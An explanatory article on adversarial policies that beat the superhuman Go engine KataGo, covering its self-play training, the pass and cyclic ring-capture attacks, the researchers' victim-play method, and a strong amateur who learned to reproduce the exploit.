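# Cyclic-group exploits against superhuman Go engines and the limits of training on wins

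## How does a Go engine learn from wins and losses?

KataGo is a free, open-source engine (a game-playing program) for the board game Go. David Wu released it in February 2019, and volunteers now supply the computing power for its training. It learned to play better than any human by playing tens of millions of games against itself and adjusting to the results.

KataGo also has a strange weakness, which is that it can lose to a program that human amateurs beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes this program, which was trained only to beat KataGo. It wins most of their games by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. People have since learned the method and used it themselves. Training KataGo further on ring positions stopped the original attacker, but not newly trained ones.

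The case interests AI safety researchers because KataGo's training signal is so clean. Many AI systems learn from the ratings of people, who make mistakes, but a Go engine learns from the result of a game, which a short piece of code can work out. KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups therefore didn't come from incorrect grades. The remaining question is whether a signal this clear is enough to produce sound play in positions that training rarely reaches.

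### The rules

John Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) sets out the game in ten short rules, known as the Tromp-Taylor rules. Black and White take turns placing one stone on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, starting with Black, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when an opponent's stone fills the last liberty, the entire group comes off the board. A group can be any size, so a player who misjudges a group of sixty stones can lose all sixty in one move.

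In this corner-sized example X is Black, O is White and a dot is an empty point.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . X . X O . .
6   X X X X O . .
5   O O O O . . .
4   . . . . . . .
3   . . . . X X .
2   . . . X O O .
1   . . . . X X .
```

White's two stones at E2 and F2 have a single liberty, G2. If Black plays there, both come off.

The six black stones at the top are safe even though White has surrounded them. Their two liberties, A7 and C7, are eyes, which are empty points that Black's own stones enclose. To capture the group, White would have to fill both, but can only fill one at a time. A white stone at A7 would have no liberties while the black group still had C7, so the move is either illegal or suicidal, depending on the rules. A group with two eyes is permanently alive. A surrounded group with one eye is usually dead, because the opponent can fill the outside liberties first and the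 eye last. When two groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and the outcome depends on counting them correctly.

Human players seldom play out a hopeless position. SmartGo's *What is Go?*, a beginner's guide, explains that they leave dead stones on the board and count them for the opponent at the end. It also describes seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both groups stay on the board and count as alive.

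Some captures allow an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position, so two players could repeat these captures forever. The superko rule prevents this by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A player who wants to recapture therefore makes a threat elsewhere, waits for the reply and then takes back. Go players call this exchange a ko fight.

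A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side gets one point for every stone it has on the board and one for every empty point that only its stones surround. White usually receives a few extra points, called komi, for moving second.

### From finished games to a stronger network

KataGo uses a training method from the AI company DeepMind. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from random play, with no human games to imitate. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero is a more general form of the method that also handles chess and shogi.

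The core of such an engine is a neural network that takes in a board position and has two main outputs: a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value head, which estimates who will win. Most of the network's layers are convolutional, meaning that each one combines information from a point and its near neighbours, so information about distant stones has to travel across the board layer by layer. Go suits this design because liberties depend only on which points are adjacent, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* argues (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). KataGo adds a few layers that compute averages and maximums over the whole board, so that local calculations can take some account of the global situation.

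The network can play on its own by picking the move with the highest probability. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) makes it much stronger by looking ahead. Each step of the search, a visit, starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations. At every turn it follows the move c that has the largest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far beyond c, from the viewpoint of the player to move. P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits through c so far, and N is the total number of visits over all the alternatives. The constant 1.1 comes from *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the engine updates the averages along the path. Once the visits run out, the engine chooses its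 move based on the visit counts.

The formula concentrates the search on moves the network already expects to be good. Suppose the policy head gives one move 60% and another 2%, and a single visit to the unlikely move rates it 0.3 worse than the other on a scale from −1 to 1. If those are the only candidates and the evaluations don't change, the search needs roughly 860 visits before it tries the unlikely move again. This is usually a sensible way to save computation, but the search can miss the unlikely move when it is the one that would rescue the game.

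Training then repeats a cycle:

1. The current network plays games against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 visits per move. In KataGo's first main run, a random quarter of the moves got a full search of 600 visits, later 1,000, and the rest got a quick one of 100, later 200. Only the fully searched positions went into the training data.
2. When a game ends, the program scores the board and labels the recorded positions with the winner.
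3. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights. It pushes the policy head towards the search's distribution of visits, and the value head towards the actual result.
4. The updated network takes over the self-play if it passes a test match. KataGo's test was lenient, at least 100 wins in 200 games against the current network.

The basic quantity that KataGo's training minimises is

L = −1.5 Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂ + a small penalty on large weights.

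The first sum is over the two possible results, where z is 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the other, and ẑ is the value head's probability for each. The second is over moves, where π is the share of search visits a move received (after some pruning of exploratory visits) and π̂ is the policy head's probability for that move. A position adds about 0.015 to the first term if the value head gave the eventual winner a 99% chance, and 6.9 if it gave the loser 99%. Training therefore penalizes confident errors heavily, but only if they occur in the games.

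Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "policy improvement operator". It usually chooses much better moves than the network's first guesses, so training the network to imitate those choices gives the next round of search a better starting point. But only finished games have known results, and the search relies on the value head to evaluate every other position in the tree. If the value head misjudges all the positions the search can reach in the same way, averaging a thousand of its estimates doesn't remove the error.

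A subtler limit is that the labels record who won when the engine played both sides. Suppose a large group can be captured, but neither side finds the capture. The group survives and its owner wins. The label records the result correctly, but the network learns from it that the position favors the owner, even though the opponent could have captured the group.

What the engine learns therefore depends on the self-play distribution, meaning the positions that occur in self-play games, weighted by how often they occur. Wu deliberately widened this distribution. The program varied the rules, komi and board size, and gave Black extra opening moves in 5% of games. It started another 5% with deliberately odd openings, and at 2.5% of positions it branched off to try an alternative move. One aim was to expose KataGo to positions that result from bad play on both sides, which strong self-play would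 never produce. Since December 2022, the project has also started a small share of games from positions with the ring attack under way.

KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning. But once its search has put the losing side's chances below 5% for five turns in a row, it reduces the number of search visits and starts dropping positions from the training data. As the estimated chance approaches zero, it keeps only one position in ten. This still keeps more data than resigning, which would discard the rest of the game. However, a position the engine wrongly treats as settled gets less training than one it treats as open.

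### Where KataGo departs from a pure win signal

The process described so far is close to plain AlphaZero, but KataGo differs from it slightly. When Wu announced the paper on a computer Go mailing list in March 2019, he said that some of its ideas "deviate a little from 'pure zero'", though training still starts from random play and uses no human games.

The network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game, the final score difference, and the opponent's next reply. Wu added the first two because a win or loss alone doesn't show where on the board the game went wrong, whereas an ownership error shows which area the network misjudged. In trial runs of about two days, training without the ownership and score predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength, and training without the reply prediction took 1.3 times as long.

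Score also enters into the choice of moves. The search maximises the sum of two utilities, and V(c) in the formula above is an average of that sum. The first utility is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b),

where x is the final score difference, x₀ the difference the network predicted at the start of the search and b the width of the board. (The factor was 0.5 for the first two days of the run.) On a full-size board, finishing ten points better than predicted adds about 0.12, as much as a rise of six percentage points in the chance of winning. The score term can never reach 0.4 in either direction, so a certain win always beats a certain loss. Between uncertain prospects, though, KataGo will trade a little safety for points. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post from the trading firm where Wu worked, credits this term with KataGo's good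 play in games that it starts at a large disadvantage.

KataGo's search uses the score prediction directly, while the heads that predict ownership and the opponent's reply serve only to speed up training. Wang and colleagues name only those last two heads, but write that none of the extra heads' outputs play a part in actual games, which is wrong for the score prediction.

The third difference is in the input. AlphaGo Zero received only the stones and the recent history of the board. KataGo also receives precomputed features of the position: which stones have one, two or three liberties, which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder (a chase of repeated capture threats), and which areas are "pass-alive" (safe even if their owner passes for the rest of the game). Removing these features, along with two small shortcuts for ending games, slowed training by a factor of about 1.55. The liberty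 count stops at three, so the network has to compute any larger number itself.

For the most part, these additions do not spoil KataGo as a test of what a win signal can teach. Ownership and score are calculated from the same final board as the winner, by the same arithmetic, and losing a huge group does severe damage on all three measures. If anything, the additions give the engine more reason to protect its large groups. The one real concern is that the score term might lead an engine to play for extra points when it should be making its position safe. But Facebook's engine ELF OpenGo, which Jane Street's post contrasts with KataGo on the use of score, also loses to people who use the ring attack.

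### Who decides who won

When people play Go, they agree at the end on which stones are dead, and a referee may have to settle a dispute. A training program needs a rule it can apply automatically. Silver and colleagues chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for AlphaGo Zero because human scoring is ambiguous when a game stops before the borders are complete. Under Tromp-Taylor, a stone on the board when play ends counts for its owner, even if it looks certain to be captured, so an opponent who wants those points has to capture it.

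KataGo's self-play relaxes this in one respect by removing stones stranded inside an opponent's pass-alive area. A program can still calculate which stones to remove, because an algorithm from 1976 can prove such areas safe. KataGo's published rules also include a close imitation of Japanese scoring that programs can use "completely without need for outside adjudication".

The reward is unambiguous because the rules determine the winner and the code computes the result. No person grades the moves along the way, so moves get credit only for the game's result, regardless of how they look. The usual gap between what designers measure and what they want is also absent, since winning is the purpose of the game.

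A win or loss still gives the engine little information about each move. A game may last a few hundred moves, and all of them share what Wu calls "one noisy binary result". The result always records the winner correctly, but training on it can easily reward a blunder that the opponent failed to punish.

### How strong is KataGo?

A Go engine's strength depends on how long it searches, so a claim about its strength means little without the number of visits per move. Strength is usually measured on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Wang and colleagues estimated ratings on the scale of goratings.org, a site that ranks professionals, where the top player was then rated 3,845. They estimated that the network they attacked was superhuman above 128 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) uses an explicit threshold for superhuman strength,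 the highest human rating the site had ever recorded, which was 3,877 in May 2024. It rates some later KataGo networks above that threshold with only 64 visits.

| Player | Visits per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Network that Wang and colleagues attacked | 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| Same network | 8 | 3,063 |
| Highest human rating on record | n/a | 3,877 |
| KataGo network of December 2023 | 64 | 3,951 |
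| KataGo network of May 2024 | 64 | 3,967 |
| Network that Wang and colleagues attacked | 512 | 4,500 |
| Same network | 4,096 | 5,124 |

The figures come from a chain of comparisons, not from games between these versions of KataGo and human professionals. The chain begins with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while using 80,000 visits. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, so they placed it 400 points above that player, at 4,245. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, and the best network in Wu's paper was slightly stronger again, so they rated Wu's network at 4,395 with 80,000 visits. The newer KataGo network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against Wu's network at 1,600 visits, a deficit of 823 points. Wang and colleagues extrapolated that Wu's network would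 gain another 834 points by going from 1,600 visits to 80,000. Subtracting both numbers from 4,395 gives the newer network a rating of 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and its ratings with search build on that number.

Parts of this estimate are uncertain. Twenty straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would make ELF's lead over its opponents nearer 280 Elo points than 400. The extrapolation assumes that strength keeps growing with the logarithm of the visits. The method also assumes that Elo is transitive, so that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the players that opponent beats, but the ring attack is a counterexample.

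Results from the online server KGS provide a rough independent check on the estimate at the bottom of the scale. Bots there running a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked among the top 100 or so European players, which fits the estimate. Near the superhuman threshold, an error of one or two hundred points matters, so the difference between 64 and 128 visits is uncertain. Such an error hardly matters at 4,096 visits, where the estimate is more than 1,200 points above the highest human rating ever recorded.

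## How were the winning attacks found?

A player can have a very high rating and still lose badly to one particular opponent, if the two have never met. Game theorists measure this risk with a player's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains against it compared with perfect play on both sides:

exploitability of π = max u(σ, π) − v.

Here π is the fixed player, and u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent σ against it. The maximum is over every possible σ, and v is the average result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.

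Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, which has about 10^172 possible states, but any actual opponent gives a lower bound. If an opponent wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, then KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a possible 1.

Self-play gave some reason to expect a much lower value. Each copy of the engine can punish the other's weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They knew KataGo must have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex, but they expected self-play to have removed the ones that were easy to find.

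### Earlier attacks on trained players

The basic method comes from simulated robotics. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked players that had learned simple physical contests through self-play. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. A blocker that had also learned through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. An adversary trained to beat this runner stopped it in 86%, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The adversary never stood up, but lay contorted on the ground while the runner failed to get past.

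To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in the way. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes, so strange behavior alone wasn't enough. Further training against the adversary protected the runner from it, but running the attack again produced a new one.

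These robots were not especially good at their sports, so it remained possible that stronger players would be harder to exploit. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger player, a DeepMind replica of AlphaZero. Their method holds the opponent's behaviour fixed, which turns the game into a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle. The attacker also searches ahead, using the opponent's own policy for the opponent's turns. In Go, it won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

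It's unclear whether that version of AlphaZero was superhuman. It had never played KataGo or a person, and outsiders couldn't test it because DeepMind had not released it. Wang and colleagues used older programs of known strength to estimate its rating on the professional scale. Their estimates ranged from 3,174 to 3,813 Elo, depending on which program they started from. Even the highest estimate is slightly below the top human's rating.

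### What the attacker may do

Wang and colleagues' threat model, which defines what the adversary can see and do, is fairly restrictive. The adversary plays ordinary games of Go, where it can only make legal moves or pass. It can feed any position into the victim's network and read the output, but it can't access the network's weights. The victim is frozen, so it learns nothing during or between games.

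Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program is in this position. The restriction on weights was voluntary, since KataGo's are public, but it makes the result relevant to programs whose weights are private. The requirement of legal play also matters because another group had recently induced errors in KataGo by adding two well-chosen moves to the board, which no real opponent can do. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

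The researchers also tracked how much computation the attack used. Otherwise, the easiest way to beat KataGo would be to train a copy of it for longer or let the copy search more deeply, and neither would reveal a specific weakness. They wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats.

### Training against a frozen victim

The training procedure closely follows KataGo's own. The main change is that the adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself, and learns only from positions where it is the adversary's turn. Learning from the victim's turns as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play.

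The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and takes about a fiftieth as much computation to evaluate. It starts from random weights. Copying the victim's weights would have broken the threat model and might have produced a slightly better KataGo instead of an opponent with unusual strategies.

With a random start, the adversary loses practically every game, so wins and losses give it almost nothing to learn from. The additional predictions in KataGo's training help because even a lost game shows who ended up owning each part of the board.

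The other remedy is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult opponents. KataGo's project publishes the networks from its entire training history, so the adversary can begin against an early one and move up when it wins often enough. The longest curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a network as small as the adversary's own and worked through eleven versions, all without search, up to the strongest confidently rated network available. The network then stayed the same while the number of visits roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. To advance, the adversary needed a win rate of 50% in the stages without search and 75% in the stages with search.

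This part of the method uses earlier versions of the victim, which the threat model doesn't mention. An attacker of a closed program might have only the final version. Reducing its search would still make it easier to beat, but a beginner that makes random moves would struggle against even the weakest setting of a professional-level engine.

### Predicting the victim's replies

Tree search has to predict the opponent's moves. In self-play, the engine can use its own network for both sides because the opponent is a copy of itself. In victim-play, doing this would prepare the adversary for an opponent that plays like itself rather than like the victim. Wang and colleagues therefore developed adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), which uses the victim's network on the victim's turns. They tested three versions, which differ in how accurately they simulate the victim.

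The variant that needs the least compute is A-MCTS-S (the S stands for "sample"). The search chooses the adversary's moves with the usual formula and draws the victim's moves at random from the probabilities given by the victim's policy head. This takes one evaluation of the victim's network per simulated reply. It's an almost exact model of a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates the strength of one that does.

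A-MCTS-S++ simulates the victim slightly more accurately by averaging the policy head's output over rotated and reflected copies of the board, as KataGo does when it chooses a move. Simulating the victim this way takes up to eight times as much compute.

A-MCTS-R ("recursive") simulates the victim's full search every time the adversary's search tree reaches the victim's turn. This multiplies the adversary's computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 could need about 2.5 million simulated visits to choose one move. The predicted move can still be wrong, because KataGo's search is partly random.

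A-MCTS-S, the version of the search that needs the least compute, was good enough to train both main adversaries, at 600 visits per move. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, A-MCTS-S++ did no better than A-MCTS-S. The recursive version improved the results of an earlier, weaker adversary, but it made no difference to the final one against victims with up to 128 visits, and larger tests required too much compute.

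Better prediction might still help against a victim that searches very deeply. Wang and colleagues examined nine games that the adversary lost to KataGo at a million visits and found that it had been winning five of them before it made a mistake. Simulating the victim's search would have prevented all five mistakes. Only 10 simulated visits would have been enough to prevent one or two of them, but another would have required 100,000. The win rates below may therefore understate what the same adversary could achieve with more computation.

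The adversary did best when its own search used 128 to 600 visits. Searching more didn't help and may have hurt. An opponent that was beating KataGo by reading further ahead would have done better with more search.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It takes one corner of the board and lets KataGo surround the rest. Then it places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where they have almost no chance of surviving. KataGo is far ahead by any human count and passes. The adversary passes in reply, which ends the game before KataGo has captured those stones.

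This miniature board shows the effect. X is the adversary and O is KataGo.

```
    A B C D E F G
7   . . . . . . .
6   . X O . . . .
5   . O . O O O O
4   . . . O X X X
3   . . . O X . .
2   . . . O X X X
1   . . . O X . .
```

Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary gets 12 points for its eight stones and four empty points in the corner, and one more for the stray stone at B6. KataGo gets ten points for its stones. The other 26 empty points count for neither side because they form one connected region that touches both KataGo's stones and the stray stone. Leaving komi aside, KataGo loses 13 to 10. If it had captured the stone at B6 before passing, it would have won 37 to 12.

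On a full-size board the difference is much larger. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games against KataGo without search, and KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, KataGo's value head always gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning, and on average the network predicted a win by 134.5 points. The game was actually one move from ending, and KataGo lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's value head put the adversary's chances at 98.6%, which was almost exactly right, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network hadn't learned to because such games look so different from self-play.

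The strongest version of this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. Some older networks were even easier to beat. Playing without search, one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a program that placed its stones at random.

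The attack stops working once KataGo searches even a little. At 8 visits the adversary won 15% of games with the lower-compute search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits the recursive version won 8%, and by 32 the adversary couldn't exploit KataGo at all. The first version of the study, a 2022 workshop paper called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, reported a much stronger result. Its abstract relied on the pass attack alone and gave a win rate above 50% against KataGo with "enough search to be near-superhuman". Wu tried to reproduce the effect with search and couldn't, according to *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

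Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by hand. They changed KataGo's code so that it can pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive (permanently safe) territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,600 of its test games. The patch made KataGo slightly weaker, by roughly 30 Elo points, and it won about 46% of its games against the unpatched version.

The patch also created a new weakness, because the patched engine can't pass in a seki standoff, where passing is often the right move. Another adversary, trained from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to win by setting up sekis. It lost to the unpatched engine, which doesn't have this weakness.

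### Does the pass attack only exploit a scoring convention?

Many Go players were unimpressed, because two humans who reached one of these final positions would agree that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. On this view, KataGo played sensibly and lost on a technicality of computer scoring, perhaps because it had learned to play by human rules.

The last part of that explanation is wrong. KataGo's network receives the rules of each game as an input, and in these games the input matched the rules that decided the result. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass earlier as a courtesy to human opponents. The rules used in these games were at least as common in KataGo's training as any others. Wu estimates that they made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 20% including close variants.

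A more careful version of the objection cites KataGo's self-play rules, which remove stray stones from pass-alive areas before counting. One critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that KataGo had therefore trained under a different rule from the one used in the games it lost, but withdrew the claim after checking the definition of pass-alive. KataGo's groups in the published games weren't pass-alive, so its training rules would have scored those games as losses too. Looking a few moves ahead also stops KataGo from passing, which is hard to explain if it was correctly following a different rule.

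A better argument is that the error is real but unimportant. The policy head suggests moves for the search to check, and people rarely run KataGo with so little search that nothing gets checked. One participant in the same discussion added that training the network to recognise these positions would take up capacity it could use for normal Go. This seems right for the pass attack. The network makes a bad error under rules it trained on, but a normally configured KataGo wouldn't lose a game because of it.

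Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, concede that the attack affects play only under computer rules, but argue that KataGo's safety under human rules is mostly luck, because nothing about how humans play is built into it. They also suggest that the flaw lasted for years because human players couldn't use it and so never discovered it.

### The cyclic adversary

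With the patch in place, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure from a new random start. This time the adversary learned the ring attack. It is called the "cyclic adversary" because the ring is known as a cyclic group. The scoring objection doesn't apply to this attack, because the adversary captures the stones during play and KataGo would lose under any scoring rules.

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the following matches.

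| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched KataGo | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained only against the patched engine, so its results against the unpatched one show that it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch.

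The rows with 4,096 visits are the strongest evidence, since they combine a clearly superhuman victim with about a thousand games each. With only fifty games, a result of 72% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the apparent drop between one million and ten million visits could be chance. To finish those games in a reasonable time, KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which makes it somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread. Even so, KataGo lost most of the games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

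The adversary wins or loses by a large margin because it either captures the ring or ends up with very little. *Cyclic attack*, the project's page of sample games, includes eight against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The true share is probably a bit lower, because KataGo's total is a minimum estimate. After using 4.7% of KataGo's computation, the adversary was already winning 65% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits, and after 7.6% it was winning 94%. The second half of the training mostly prepared it for victims that searched more.

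Despite these results, the adversary is a poor Go player. One member of the research team, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other, and beat the pass adversary even more easily. The team put the cyclic adversary on the public server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. It predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which probably hurt its play. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have made much difference, because the adversary does much worse even against other versions of KataGo that it wasn't trained against.

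### Was the contest fair?

The adversary played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Someone who practised a million games against an exact copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would presumably also find a weakness, and beating him that way wouldn't prove much about his chess. However, a human champion would notice after losing a few games to the same plan, while the frozen KataGo kept losing to it for hundreds of games.

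These matches measure how exploitable one fixed version of KataGo is, and they don't show what would happen if KataGo could keep learning between games. But most people use a fixed version. Gleave and colleagues note that freezing a system after testing is standard practice where safety matters, because further training could introduce new faults. An attacker who can get hold of such a system can prepare for as long as their resources allow.

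The amount of preparation also can't explain the result by itself. No amount of practice would help against a perfect player, so what matters is how large a weakness the practice uncovered and how much compute that took. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. The larger KataGo networks released around the same time were at most about 150 points stronger than the victim, enough to win 70% of games against it. Ordinary training with another 14% of compute is very unlikely to have added 620 points, and the adversary's losses to novices show that it had not become a stronger player in general.

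The 14% figure also exaggerates how much the adversary had to learn. The adversary trained on a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo needed. Those games used a lot of compute mainly because the victim searched up to 131,072 visits for each of its moves, and that search counts toward the attacker's total.

The cyclic adversary wins with both colours and against victims with very different amounts of search, and a person who studied its games learned to beat KataGo without a computer's help. This shows that the adversary isn't replaying the moves of a single game that the victim lost, which would be an easy way to beat a frozen opponent.

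Specialists in multi-agent systems complained instead that the result wasn't news. One pointed out on Twitter, in remarks quoted in the LessWrong discussion, that textbooks already explain why simple self-play can produce exploitable players. The researchers agreed that such a specialist had no reason to be surprised, but said that most of the machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail.

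## How does the attack on ring-shaped groups work, and who can play it?

In a ring attack, the attacker has a small group in the middle, KataGo's ring surrounds it, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring. This simplified position shows part of a larger board, with X as the attacker and O as KataGo.

```
    A B C D E F G H
8   X X X . X X X X
7   X O O O O O O X
6   X O X X X X O X
5   . O X . . X O X
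4   X O X . . X O X
3   X O X X X X O .
2   X O O O O O O X
1   X X X X X X X X
```

X can capture O's 20-stone ring even though the twelve X stones inside it would ordinarily be judged dead. Those stones have only one eye, the two-by-two space in the centre, and no way out, so O seems to own all 36 points inside the outer wall. But the ring has only three liberties left, at D8, A5 and H3, while O needs at least four moves to fill the eye and capture the stones inside. X can therefore fill the ring's liberties in time, even if O moves first. As long as O can't break through the outer wall, the 36 points then go to X, which changes the score by 72.

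Strong players routinely count races like this, and KataGo gets most of them right. But its network misjudges them when the group under attack forms a large ring. Wu suspects that Go programs in general have trouble with ring-shaped groups, which rarely occur in normal play.

### One game in stages

Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, analysed a typical win for the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary played White against the patched KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

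The adversary opens so badly that after nine moves KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also have a large advantage. On move 20 the adversary starts building the inside group, a small square formation that an experienced player would call dead. It plays its other stones mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves KataGo in control of the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the attack, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often doesn't answer the adversary's later moves there.

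On move 74 the adversary begins to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the loop of KataGo stones around them, which is not connected to KataGo's other groups.

KataGo had its last chance to save the ring on move 189. Several simple moves would have done so and won the game by a huge margin, and the analysis suggests that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and although the game continued for another 109 moves, it could no longer save the ring.

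The trap closed longer before the capture when KataGo searched more. The team counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 of the adversary's wins at 1,600 visits and 8.4 in 25 wins at ten million. The wins at 1,600 visits came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The later version had apparently learned to set traps that take longer to play out, so a search has to look further ahead to find them.

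The team also examined ten games the adversary lost. In all ten, a ring had formed, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or with one more correct move, but let it escape. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. This might mean KataGo had recognised the danger, but most of its moves were also ordinary ways to finish off a game it was winning easily.

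The adversary learned this plan gradually. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, it was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but most of them weren't rings. It surrounded them with ko fights and with single stones that KataGo could have captured in one move. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. Capturing rings became its main strategy at around 270 million steps, but it didn't start to win consistently against victims that searched more until near 500 million.

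During the same period, the adversary got worse against one of KataGo's weakest early networks. When that network was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring-shaped group. Stronger networks make fewer of these moves, which is normally an advantage, but here it left the group undefended.

The plan also needs space. The adversary only builds rings, and only wins, on boards of at least 12 by 12 points.

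### KataGo's forecast during the attack

In games that KataGo loses to the ring attack, its own estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture.

By then the forecast is too late to serve as a warning, because the last chance to save the ring usually came several moves earlier, when KataGo still rated the game as practically won. Someone relying on the displayed winning chances would have had no reason to look for a defence.

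Wang and colleagues also measured the average error of these forecasts at 4,096 visits. In games that KataGo lost, the error stayed high until about 40 or 50 moves from the end, then fell close to its level in ordinary self-play. This fits a sudden collapse around the time of the capture, since play often continues for a while afterwards.

KataGo's forecast sometimes swings wildly before it collapses. In one randomly chosen game, this happened between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before the forecast settled on a loss. The adversary's forecasts change much more slowly and are less confident.

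### A strong amateur learns the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, without a computer's help during play. He is a very strong amateur, ranked 6 dan. Go ranks run down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan, and few amateurs get beyond 6 or 7 dan. One rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets before the game starts.

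His method has three steps:

1. Build an inside group and let KataGo surround it, or lure it into doing so.
2. Surround the resulting ring.
3. Make the capture certain before KataGo defends.

He also has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The ring can form without KataGo playing badly. In one game, Pelrine arranged the stones so that KataGo's best move filled the gap in the ring.

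Pelrine's largest set of results is against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot that played on the KGS server and had no connection to the team. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of his records. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, his true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%. The bot's number of visits is not on record, so its rank is the best available guide to its strength.

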